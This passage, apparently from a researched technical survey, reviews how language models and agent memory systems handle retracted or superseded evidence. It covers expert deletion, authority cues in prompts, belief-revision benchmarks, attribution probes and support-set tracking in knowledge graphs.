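The largest version had a public expert and seven others, for subjects such as news, mathematics and academic papers. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. With all its experts, the model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

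In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A mixture of experts trained on all the same data together scored 51.5, but training it took about twice as much computation. Running FlexOlmo also takes more computation than running an ordinary model. One version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much per token as a standard model with 7 billion parameters.

This design removes whole datasets, which is too coarse for most retractions. Deleting the academic expert because of one paper would also remove everything the model learned from the others. Retraining that expert without the paper would take 50 billion tokens, which is a twentieth of what the public model needed but still a lot of training for one retraction.

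Deleting an expert also leaves the shared public weights unchanged. The researchers tried to keep the datasets separate, but they used an automatic classifier to remove news from the public web text, and any article it missed would have stayed there. A retracted finding could also remain in the news or Reddit expert after the academic expert is deleted. An optional last step adjusts the whole router on public documents chosen to resemble the private ones. If the developer uses it, the private datasets have some influence on the router settings for every expert, so strict removal would mean repeating that step.

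Limited-memory language models keep individual facts, rather than whole documents, in an external database. A developer moves factual statements from the pretraining text into the database and trains the model to look them up when it needs them. If the training objective skips the words that a lookup returns, training does little to make the model memorize them. The developer could then withdraw a single fact by deleting its entry.

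Keeping facts in a database instead of the model's weights would require extracting them from an enormous amount of text and running a lookup for each fact the model uses. Anything the extraction missed would still end up in the weights, and so might findings that don't fit into a database entry, such as a result that holds only for older patients. The database would also need a record of which papers support each entry, so that a retraction removed only the facts with no other support.

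## Revising a belief when the prompt carries new evidence

Editing and unlearning change a model's weights. Putting a retraction notice in the prompt is much simpler, because it requires no training or access to the weights. Gracia's dated labels worked well with the larger models, but those labels made the right answer clear. Most prompts contain weaker evidence, such as a passage that contradicts what the model learned, or two passages that contradict each other.

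### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested what makes a model repeat a false statement from its prompt instead of the fact it learned in training. They kept the false statement the same and changed how much authority the prompt gave it. For example, one prompt contained the claim that grass is definitely purple, and another contained an unverified rumour that it is. The model then chose from 12 colours.

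Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer for about 90% of the high-authority prompts and 14% of the low-authority ones. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference.

The researchers then looked for the cause in the model's activations:

1. They took prompts that stated the true colour, so that context and memory agreed, and wrote high-authority and low-authority versions of each. The difference between the average activations for the two versions gave an "authority direction" at each layer.
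2. They took pairs of prompts that made the same false claim with high and low authority. They measured how far each prompt's activations lay along the authority direction and exchanged the two values at eight layers, leaving the rest of the activations alone.
3. They counted how often the model now gave the false answer.

Let p<sub>H</sub> and p<sub>L</sub> be the rates of false answers for high-authority and low-authority prompts before the exchange, and p′<sub>H</sub> and p′<sub>L</sub> the rates afterwards. The share of the gap that the exchange closes is

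$$\frac{(p_H - p'_H) + (p'_L - p_L)}{p_H - p_L}$$

This came to 68% for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30% for OLMo 2 7B. Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect, so the authority direction affects the choice.

Shih and colleagues describe the result as reproducing 30% to 68% of the shift that authority causes. This measure is generous because it reaches 100% when the two kinds of prompt produce the same number of false answers, and would reach 200% if the two numbers swapped completely. On average, each exchange moved Qwen's answers only about a third of the way to those for the opposite prompt.

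The directions also transferred poorly to other questions. On a second task, about what objects are made of, directions learned from that task closed 57% of the gap, while directions learned from the colour prompts closed only 9%. Values from the colour prompts transferred much better, closing 68% of the gap when the researchers inserted them along the directions for materials.

In another test, a direction in the model's activations, learned from questions about countries, perfectly separated high-authority from low-authority prompts about states. But changing the activations along that direction at any one layer had almost no effect on the answers. So a developer who wanted a model to give less weight to retracted papers couldn't expect to do it for every subject by adjusting a single authority setting.

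Irrelevant wording also changed the effect of authority. Adding redundant instructions reduced it from 45 to 12 percentage points in the prompts about countries, and from 49 to 7 in those about states. A retraction notice might similarly work in one prompt but fail in a longer one with the same facts.

### When two passages conflict

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or company, and asked which value was right. They invented the facts so that the models couldn't answer from memory. They also invented the sources, so that the models couldn't rely on the reputation of a real newspaper.

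They measured a source preference as the change in an answer's probability when the prompt names the sources:

$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Suppose a model gives table A's answer a probability of 0.50. If this rises to 0.62 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 conflicts and showed the tables in both orders.

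All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. They generally favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

This ranking may be a sensible default when a reader knows nothing else about the sources. It helps little with retractions, because a paper and its retraction notice usually come from the same journal.

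The source a model said was more credible wasn't always the one it followed. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its behaviour but was significantly stronger, and in 38 it went in the opposite direction. The models also seldom declined to choose. When the researchers named no sources and added the option "Can't be answered", 8 of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 10%, although nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict.

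Repetition easily reversed the preference for government sources. The researchers put one table from a government agency against a claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift in preference | What the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
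| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |

The number of copies mattered far more than the number of sources, even though the prompt showed that both copies came from one user. This is the same mistake as treating paper B as new evidence when it only copied paper A. If a retrieval system returned a retracted paper along with several copies of its abstract, they might therefore outweigh a single retraction notice.

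Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it was not. Combining this training with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government agency competed with an unnamed source, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the agency. The training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

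The method preserves the model's initial ranking, even if it is a poor one. The tests measured the probability of an immediate answer, so they don't show what models would do if they could reason first.

### Judging a source and using the judgement

A model may follow a poor source because it overrates the source, or because it rates the source correctly but doesn't use the rating. Learn2Discern, a 2026 benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, separates these failures. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) describes how the benchmark attributes altered answers to real news sites that have independent reliability scores.

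*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) quantifies the same distinction. How much models changed their answers had a correlation of only 0.089 with the sources' actual reliability, but 0.46 with the models' own reliability ratings. So the models used their ratings to some extent, and much of the problem was that the ratings were wrong. The models also showed the second failure, not fully using their ratings, since 0.46 is far from a perfect correlation. This failure may be worse when models aren't asked for ratings, because rating each source just before answering could have prompted them to use the rating.

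Bigger and newer models were generally better at distinguishing true claims from false ones, but no better at relying on good sources. The set-up may explain part of this weakness, because the model had only a user's word that the source had made the claim.

Models do better when the prompt contains a source's track record. Guan gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 20-week log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers. One villager was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models rated a new forecast 16 to 41 points more likely when it came from the better forecaster.

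In five of the six models, this trust extended to other natural claims, such as that conditions in the goat pens caused a fever, but hardly at all to claims about spirits. The claims about spirits started near zero, which left little room for a difference. But for four of those five models, the gap remained when the prompt cast the model as a villager in a place where people believe in spirits.

Some limit of this kind is reasonable, since being right about rivers is weak evidence of being right about anything else. A record also can't replace a retraction notice, because even a good forecaster is sometimes wrong, and the record doesn't show whether this particular claim is wrong.

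### Tests of revision

Besides following the better source, a model revising a belief has to work out which of its earlier conclusions still hold. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) introduced an early test of this, called Belief-R, in *Belief Revision*. It begins with two premises, for example that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she does have one. The model should conclude that she will study late.

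The test then adds a third premise. When the premise is "She will study late if the library stays open", people tend to become unsure of the conclusion, because a closed library would stop her. When it is "She will study late if she has textbooks to read", they tend to keep the conclusion, because textbooks are another reason to go.

The score averages a model's accuracy on the cases where it should change its conclusion and the cases where it should keep it. The researchers tested about 30 models, and the best scored around 50%, which a model could also achieve by never changing its conclusion. Models that were better at updating were usually worse at keeping conclusions that were still correct, and prompting them to reason step by step made little difference. The models included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

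The benchmark's answers are also debatable. The researchers took them from annotators' majority judgements, but the question was what *necessarily* follows from the premises. In classical logic, the first two premises imply that she will study late, and adding more premises cannot change that. A model that kept its conclusion was therefore reasoning validly, even when the benchmark counted it as wrong.

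In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this dispute by using puzzles whose answers a program can calculate. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, gives a model a fixed list of possible rules or circuit faults. The model receives evidence over several turns, and after each turn it has to name every possibility that still fits.

A small example in the same format has three possible rules for three numbers: they ascend, their sum is greater than 10, or their range is at most 5.

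| Evidence | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) obeys the rule | Ascending, sum, range |
| (2, 9, 12) obeys the rule | Ascending, sum |
| (9, 3, 8) breaks the rule | Ascending |
| Correction: (2, 9, 12) breaks the rule | Range |

The correction eliminates the only rule left and restores one the model had already rejected. To revise its belief correctly, the model has to go back through all the evidence, as a truth maintenance system would.

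BeliefTrack measures three kinds of failure:

- Failed stay: new evidence adds nothing, but the model's answer is wrong anyway.
- Failed update: a correction changes the right answer, and the model doesn't reach the new one.
- Failed isolation: the model answers correctly until someone adds irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority.

The researchers tried to reduce these failures with detailed instructions, and separately with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses. The reward was the number of possibilities in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in at least one of them. After the correction in the example, answering "ascending" and "range" would earn ½.

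The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B on the rule puzzles:

| | Failed stay | Failed update | Failed isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| With instructions | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Trained on rule puzzles | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| Trained on circuit puzzles | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% |

The scoring is strict because a case counts as a failure if the model makes the error in any of three attempts. If the attempts failed independently, a 60% failure rate would correspond to about 26% per attempt. Errors became more common when the correction came many turns after the mistake. In a pilot study with distracting text, three larger models, including GPT-5.2, had error rates between 20% and 47%.

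Reinforcement learning reduced failure rates by an average of 70.9% across two models, both kinds of puzzle and all three failures. Calculated from the published rates, the average reduction was about 86% on the kind of puzzle used in training and 55% on the other kind. Isolation improved even though the training included no distracting text, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to solve one puzzle.

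However, Xu and colleagues kept only corrections that changed the right answer, in both training and evaluation, which leaves an important gap in the test. They didn't test the case in which a journal retracts paper A but paper B still supports the claim about blood pressure. A model could do well on BeliefTrack by learning that a correction always means a new answer, and it would then drop claims that still have support. Adding corrections that leave the answer unchanged would be easy and would make the benchmark much more relevant to retractions.

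### Whether a citation reflects how the model answered

Models sometimes cite a passage from the prompt when their answer didn't come from it. Abbas and colleagues showed this by changing dates in the passages and asking again. Other researchers have looked in the model's activations for signs of where an answer came from, which wouldn't require altering the passages.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to predict, from a model's activations as it answered, whether the answer came from its weights or from a passage it was given. To create examples where they knew the source, they took Wikipedia passages and checked whether the model could supply a name, such as that of a person or place, without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so that a correct answer had to come from the weights.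 If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the answer had to come from the passage.

The better probes had macro-F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on new examples, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. On two other sets of questions, their accuracy ranged from 92% to over 99%. Some of this success may come from the wording of the passages, since a classifier given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68.

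The probes' scores fell to between 0.77 and 0.81 when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. When an unrelated passage happened to contain the right answer, the main probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe did little better than guessing.

The most important case for citations is when the model can answer without the passage, but the passage also contains the answer. The probe attributed 87.1% of such answers to the passage, but nobody can check this figure, because either source could have produced the answer. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each needs its own probe.

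Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) address this case more directly in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They ran a model with and without a passage, recorded how its activations changed, and used a classifier to predict from these changes whether the passage had been in the model's training data. If it had, the model could have answered from memory, but the classifier's prediction doesn't show whether it did.

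Across nine models, the classifier ranked a passage from the training data above another passage 71% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Methods based on the text's predictability did so only 55% to 60% of the time. On a different benchmark, MIMIR, the classifier did no better than guessing.

The researchers attribute the failure on MIMIR to how that benchmark chooses its passages. But their main test compares Wikipedia text from before March 2017 with text from after February 2018, and all nine models came out in 2024, so they may well have trained on some of the newer text too. The classifier could then be partly detecting the age of the text. A check with passages on similar topics gave similar results, which makes a simple difference in topic an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out an effect of age.

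Yu and colleagues say their method can't show which source produced a particular answer. The altered-date experiment is still better evidence about citations, because neither of these studies tested them.

Someone handling a retraction can run a simpler check by asking the question again without the retracted paper in the prompt. If the answer stays the same, deleting the paper from the collection won't be enough to change it. An unchanged answer doesn't prove the model ignored the paper the first time, since the paper and the weights could each have been enough to produce it.

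### After the conversation ends

Suppose a user tells a model that journals have retracted papers A and B. The model may stop recommending the drug for the rest of the conversation, but its weights haven't changed, so it is just as likely as before to recommend the drug to another user who doesn't mention the retractions. It can even lose the revision during the first conversation if the software shortens the conversation and leaves out the retractions.

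Schuster's and Xu's teams trained models to handle conflicts and corrections in general. This training changes the weights, but a model would still need to see each retraction notice in its prompt.

A temporary revision is easy to undo. If a journal reinstates a retracted paper, the user can remove the retraction notice from the prompt, whereas an edit to the weights might leave changes that interfere with other claims. But to make the correction last, the system has to store the notice outside the model and supply it every time the question comes up.

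## Keeping support records outside the model

Besides holding retraction notices, a store outside the model can record which sources each claim rests on. The weights lack such a record. Agents now build many of these stores. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps and saves notes for later use.

An agent that builds a knowledge graph from papers A, B and C might work in four stages:

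1. Extract claims. The agent stores what each paper states, such as A's claim that the drug lowers blood pressure.
2. Merge entities. Paper B uses a brand name, so the agent decides that the brand name and the chemical name mean the same drug.
3. Infer links. Rules combine stored claims into new ones, such as Z.
4. Write summaries. The agent groups related entries and writes a short text about each group.

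If a journal retracts C, C's own statements are easy to delete. But Z and the summary are separate entries that don't mention C, so a search program can still return both.

According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), the popular memory program Mem0 overwrites or deletes an entry when new information conflicts with it, which destroys the evidence too. Zep, another popular program, marks outdated links as invalid, but only one at a time, so cancelling a deadline doesn't trigger a review of the team assignments and meetings that depended on it. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) lists as an open question how reliably any of these systems can pass such changes on to the entries that depend on them.

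### Asking the model for support sets

In *Keep Your Receipts*, Vishisht Choudhary measured the problem and tested a solution. Claude Sonnet built a graph from the abstracts of 300 cancer papers, including 61 that journals had retracted. The graph had 24,381 items: 2,784 claims, 165 merges, 59 summaries and 21,373 links that followed from published rules about biomedical relations.

Choudhary then ran 300 keyword searches on the graph. A search counted as contaminated if its top ten results included an item that had no remaining support without the retracted papers. Before any cleanup, 32.2% of searches were contaminated. Ordinary deletion, which removes a claim only when every paper that stated it is gone, reduced this to 28.0%. Most of the contamination was in inferred links and summaries, which ordinary deletion does not change.

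One simple remedy is to count sources. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a system that follows links from a deleted memory to the summaries and other items built on it, and uses counts to keep the items that other memories also contributed to. But a system that relied on a count or a plain list of sources would keep Z after C was deleted, because A and B would remain.

Choudhary's system, PolyGraph, records support sets instead. When the model creates an item, it must list the item's support sets in the same response. After a withdrawal, a program keeps the items that have an intact support set, as an assumption-based truth maintenance system would. This took at most 21 milliseconds for the whole graph and required no further model calls. The records cost about $0.30 to produce and added about 10% to the size of the graph, compared with storing a plain list of sources.

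A developer who rebuilds the graph from scratch without the retracted papers can't tell which differences the retractions caused, because the model makes different choices each time. Two graphs built from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items and had no summaries in common, whereas removing the retracted papers changed only 6,248 items. The second figure is probably smaller because the software reused the model's earlier answers wherever a prompt hadn't changed. Saving the model's decisions could help, though Choudhary expects some noise to remain.

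### Auditing the records

A model can be wrong about its own reasons, so PolyGraph's records need checking. Choudhary's audit has four steps:

1. Remove the withdrawn evidence.
2. Show the model an affected item as its earlier conclusion, together with the remaining evidence, and ask whether it would still reach that conclusion. Ask five times, because the answers vary.
3. Count the item as standing if at least four attempts reproduce it, and as fallen if at most one does. Leave out the rest as undecided.
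4. Compare the result with what the support sets predicted.

The audit covered two deletions. One removed the 61 retracted papers, and the other removed every statement that used a relation judged unsound. The table shows how often the records agreed with the audit, and how many items it could decide:

| | Retracted papers | Unsound relation |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 68% of 19 | 85% of 26 |
| Summaries, one record each | 33% of 6 | 36% of 22 |
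| Summaries, one record per sentence | 100% of 61 sentences | 88% of 121 sentences |

The table leaves out the inferred links because a rule engine derived them and recorded their reasons exactly.

These samples are small, and the 33% is only two summaries out of six. Choudhary therefore ran ten more deletions, each removing a random tenth of the papers. Across these, the records wrongly kept 41% of 109 summaries and 18% of 238 merges. In a graph built from 150 US Supreme Court opinions, the records for summaries also did worse, agreeing with the audit 44% and 13% of the time, compared with 80% and 76% for merges.

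The size of the problem depends on the model. When Claude Opus built the cancer graph, its records wrongly kept 8% of the affected summaries after one deletion and 50% after the other, compared with 67% and 64% when Sonnet built it. Both are Claude models, so it is unclear how well other companies' models would do.

### Why one record fails for a summary

In the two main deletions, every wrong record for a summary caused that summary to be kept when it should have been removed. To see why, suppose the agent in the drug example writes, "The drug lowers blood pressure. Lower blood pressure reduces strokes." Either A or B supports the first sentence, and C supports the second.

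In the original prompt, Choudhary asked for the support behind each sentence, but the software stored the answers as one list for the whole summary, {{A}, {B}, {C}}. The deletion rule treats each set in that list as enough to support the whole summary. If the journal retracts C, the sets {A} and {B} are still intact, so the rule keeps both sentences, although nothing now supports the second.

A correct record for the whole summary would be the same as the label of Z, {{A, C}, {B, C}}.

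Choudhary asked the model for sets that each support the whole summary. Summaries that should have been removed then no longer remained, but most records listed only one set, so nearly any deletion that affected a summary removed all of it.

Keeping a separate list for each sentence worked better. The cleanup could remove only the unsupported sentences, which saved at least part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries. It also led the model to write more, shorter sentences from the same 59 groups of entries, with 857 sentences averaging 7 words, compared with 181 averaging 16 words before. Most of the new sentences relied on a single source statement. A list of short facts is easier to revise, but it may be less useful to someone who wants a summary to connect the facts.

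### The effect on search results

The records helped a lot even with their errors. The table gives the share of contaminated searches after each kind of cleanup:

| Cleanup | Retracted papers | Unsound relation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Follow every support record | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follow the records, but remove every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Both methods that used the records returned at least 99.8% of the results that a perfect cleanup would have returned.

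A much cruder rule, which removed every item with a withdrawn source anywhere in its history, did nearly as well. It eliminated the contamination and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of the good results. So most of the improvement came from tracking what the agent had derived from each source, and the alternative support sets added only a little. Those sets would presumably matter more in a store where many claims have several independent sources, as the blood pressure claim does.

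### What the audit counts as support

The audit tests whether the model would still produce an item, not whether the remaining sources support it. Suppose journals retract A and B, and the model sees only the remaining evidence. It may still conclude that the drug lowers blood pressure because it learned this in training. The audit would then count the claim as standing, although nothing in the store supports it.

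Some evidence for this comes from another version of the audit, in which the model had to judge whether two names meant the same thing without being shown its earlier conclusion about the merge. It accepted more merges than before, apparently because it relied on how the names looked and on its background knowledge. Choudhary notes that a person could check the affected items against the sources, but hasn't yet done this. The contamination figures have the same weakness because they also depend on the audit to classify items as contaminated.

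### Finding dependencies that nobody recorded

PolyGraph records what supports each item when the model creates it. A personal assistant's memory often has no such records, and users seldom say when something they told the assistant no longer holds. An assistant might store, as separate entries, that a user is free on Friday afternoon and that a review at 3 p.m. that day is feasible. If the user then mentions a flight that afternoon, the flight contradicts the first entry but not the second.

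Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, describe StateGraph, which looks for links of support between entries from past conversations. When two entries seem related, StateGraph uses a model to judge whether one entry would still hold if the other failed. The link is strict if the entry wouldn't hold, and weak if the entry has other support or its status would become unclear. After a change, StateGraph withdraws an entry only if a strict link has failed and nothing else supports the entry. If a weak link has failed and nothing else supports the entry, StateGraph marks it as uncertain.

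Considering one premise at a time causes problems when either of two sources is enough to support a claim. The blood pressure claim would survive the loss of A alone or B alone, so both links are weak. If journals retracted both papers, StateGraph would mark the claim as uncertain but not withdraw it. The published procedure continues only past strict links, so it would stop at that claim. Z could then stay in the store as a current fact unless StateGraph had also linked Z directly to the papers.

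Wang and colleagues compared StateGraph with their own version of CUPMem, another memory system, on 50 cases. They measured F1, which penalises both missing an affected entry and flagging an unaffected one. StateGraph scored 6.9 percentage points higher when the consequence was one step away and 26 points higher when it was at least three steps away. This fits the idea that recorded links matter most for distant consequences, but 50 cases written by StateGraph's designers are weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

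A few missing links can prevent a model from correcting outdated items. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model listed the dependencies in six invented workspaces, three times each, and found 414 of the 426 links. All 12 omissions were in one workspace, where the model missed the same four links every time. This left two outdated items outside the part of the workspace that the revising model was allowed to edit, so it couldn't have corrected them.

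An update can also agree with a source that is wrong. In an example from Lin and colleagues, x should be 0 and y should always equal 1 − x, but the store has x = 1 and y = 1, so only x is wrong. If a model "corrects" y to 0 to match the stored x, both values are wrong. When Lin and colleagues accepted all 130 revisions that one model proposed, 13 introduced new errors. None did when they accepted a change only if everything it depended on had also passed a check. With a second model, this rule blocked some correct updates.

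### Memory that several agents share

When several agents share a store, an agent can return to a task and find that the others have changed the facts it relied on. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. Each shared record includes its source, the version of the shared work it belongs to, the period for which it is valid, who may use it and what it depends on.

TRACE distinguishes two kinds of change. For an explicit change, such as a new hotel booking that replaces an old one, a program can follow the recorded replacement. An implicit change makes a record outdated without anyone saying so. For instance, if the team changes its destination, a train recommendation may no longer apply. To catch these changes, a model first scans everything that happened during the agent's absence for events that might affect the agent's records. It then checks each possible pair of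 event and record more carefully.

TRACE scored 52% on a test of implicit changes with a Qwen model, while the best of five other methods scored 30%. Without the scan and check, TRACE's score fell by about 26 percentage points. In another test, it kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected more than 98% of the invalid information. An agent that always restored its old memory or always started afresh could not have done both.

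CUPMem scored 81% to TRACE's 59% on a smaller set of implicit changes, but used about four times as many tokens. CUPMem works out the consequences of a change when it stores the new information, while TRACE does this only when an agent returns. TRACE did worse after longer absences and gave no consistent benefit when all the changes were explicit.

If someone entered a retraction in the shared record, it would be an explicit change. TRACE checks that a record has a source but not that the source is true, so it wouldn't detect an unsound paper by itself.

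### Conversations

In a long conversation, a model may rely on an assumption that the speakers have since dropped. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for this. A language model reads each message and classifies what it does, using eight operations such as reporting an observation, suggesting a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. An ordinary program then updates a record of what each claim depends on and whether it is still accepted. Before the model's next statement goes out, the program traces everything the statement depends on and flags the statement if any of it has been dropped.

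The same map shows what a withdrawal affects. He and colleagues tested this on 64 cases in which they supplied the correct dependencies. Following the links all the way found exactly the right claims in every case, while following them for one step did so in only 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain of reasoning, so a language model can do the task, but the program takes less than a microsecond and always gives the same answer.

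The map also improved answers to questions about long lists in which later entries replaced more than a third of the facts. Across five models, accuracy on direct questions was 46% to 95% with ordinary retrieval and 94% to 98% with the map. On questions that required combining facts, the map raised accuracy from at most 13% to at least 64%. The gains were much smaller in open-ended conversations, where the map helped when someone had revised a relevant premise but made no significant difference when no premise had changed.

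Each entry in the map has only one set of supporting entries, and all of them must hold for the entry to be supported. To show that either A or B is enough to support the blood pressure claim, the map would need two entries for the claim, one for each paper. If a single entry depended on both papers, retracting A would wrongly flag the claim and Z.

### Stopping only the affected actions

After an agent identifies which claims have lost support, it still has to change what it does. Suppose a hospital's agent has prepared a leaflet that relies only on paper A, a guideline that either paper A or paper B is enough to support, and a staff rota that uses neither. If a journal retracts paper A, the agent should hold back the leaflet and carry on with the guideline and the rota.

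*NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) uses 350 invented scenarios to test whether models suspend actions that have lost their support. The prompt states what each action depends on, including any alternatives and whether one report copies another, so the model only has to apply the rules. Three open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters suspended at most 6% of the actions that had just lost their support. In one set with 372 such actions, the three models suspended 17, 15 and none.

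Fine-tuning the smallest model raised this to between 63% and 86%, depending on the set of scenarios. But the training examples had to include cases where an action keeps its support. A version trained without them wrongly suspended 26 of 34 actions that still had an alternative source, while the version trained with them suspended none. Abouzahra trained only one model of each kind, so other differences could have contributed, but the result suggests that a model can learn to treat every withdrawal as a reason to stop, the mistake that BeliefTrack's corrections couldn't reveal.

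A developer may not need to train the model. In the same simulation, a simple program checked each proposed action against the recorded dependencies and blocked every one that broke the rules. The program had the correct dependencies and up-to-date information about every premise, which a real system might lack. Where a developer has good records, it seems safer to enforce them with ordinary software than to rely on the model's memory.

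### Noticing a change and repairing it

Some entries need a new value after a withdrawal. If a journal retracts A but B is independent, for example, the blood pressure claim should stay with a lower credence. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, separate two ways that this can fail. A system can miss the change, or it can notice the change and calculate the wrong new value. Their formula for accuracy on the entries that should change is

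$$\text{accuracy} = (1-m)\,r + m\,a$$

where m is the share of changes that the system misses, r is its accuracy when it recalculates an entry, and a is its accuracy on the entries it missed.

In one test, an assistant stored entries such as a list of a user's important contacts, each based on the user's own definition, and the definitions then changed. A system that never detected the changes got 7.5% of the new values right. One that detected nearly every change and had its model recalculate the values got 6.7% right. Better detection didn't help here because the model rarely recalculated the values correctly.

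None of the four open-weight models tested recalculated more than 25% of such values correctly. An exact program got at least 91% right, and the models closed most of the gap when they wrote programs to do the calculation. A developer could similarly let the model identify the studies in a store and have a program calculate the updated credences.

The MemShift tests also showed a weakness in using a model's citations to detect changes. An entry can't cite a record that arrives after the entry is written. If a new paper D reports that the drug doesn't lower blood pressure, a system that checks only A and B for changes will miss it. *Keep Your Receipts* studies only deletions, so it doesn't address this case.

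### Answers that bypass the store

A memory system can store the right facts and still give a wrong answer. *MEME* (2026) tests memory systems on questions that require them to carry a change through to related facts, and none could do this reliably with its default settings. Most had stored both the change and the rule connecting it to the other fact, but didn't retrieve the change or didn't use it. The best improvement came from having a stronger model work out the consequences when the information arrived. This approach used about 70 times as many tokens and still fell short of what the models could do when given the correct facts.

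The model can also answer from its weights, so it may repeat a retracted paper's claims even if the store no longer contains any claim that depended on that paper. The developer could then inspect every entry in the store without finding an error.

Keeping the claim in the store and marking it as withdrawn seems safer than deleting it, since an empty search result gives no sign that anything is wrong. The search program could then put the retraction in the prompt along with the claim, much as Gracia's labels did for corrected laws. None of these studies appears to have tested whether this stops a model from repeating a claim it learned in training.
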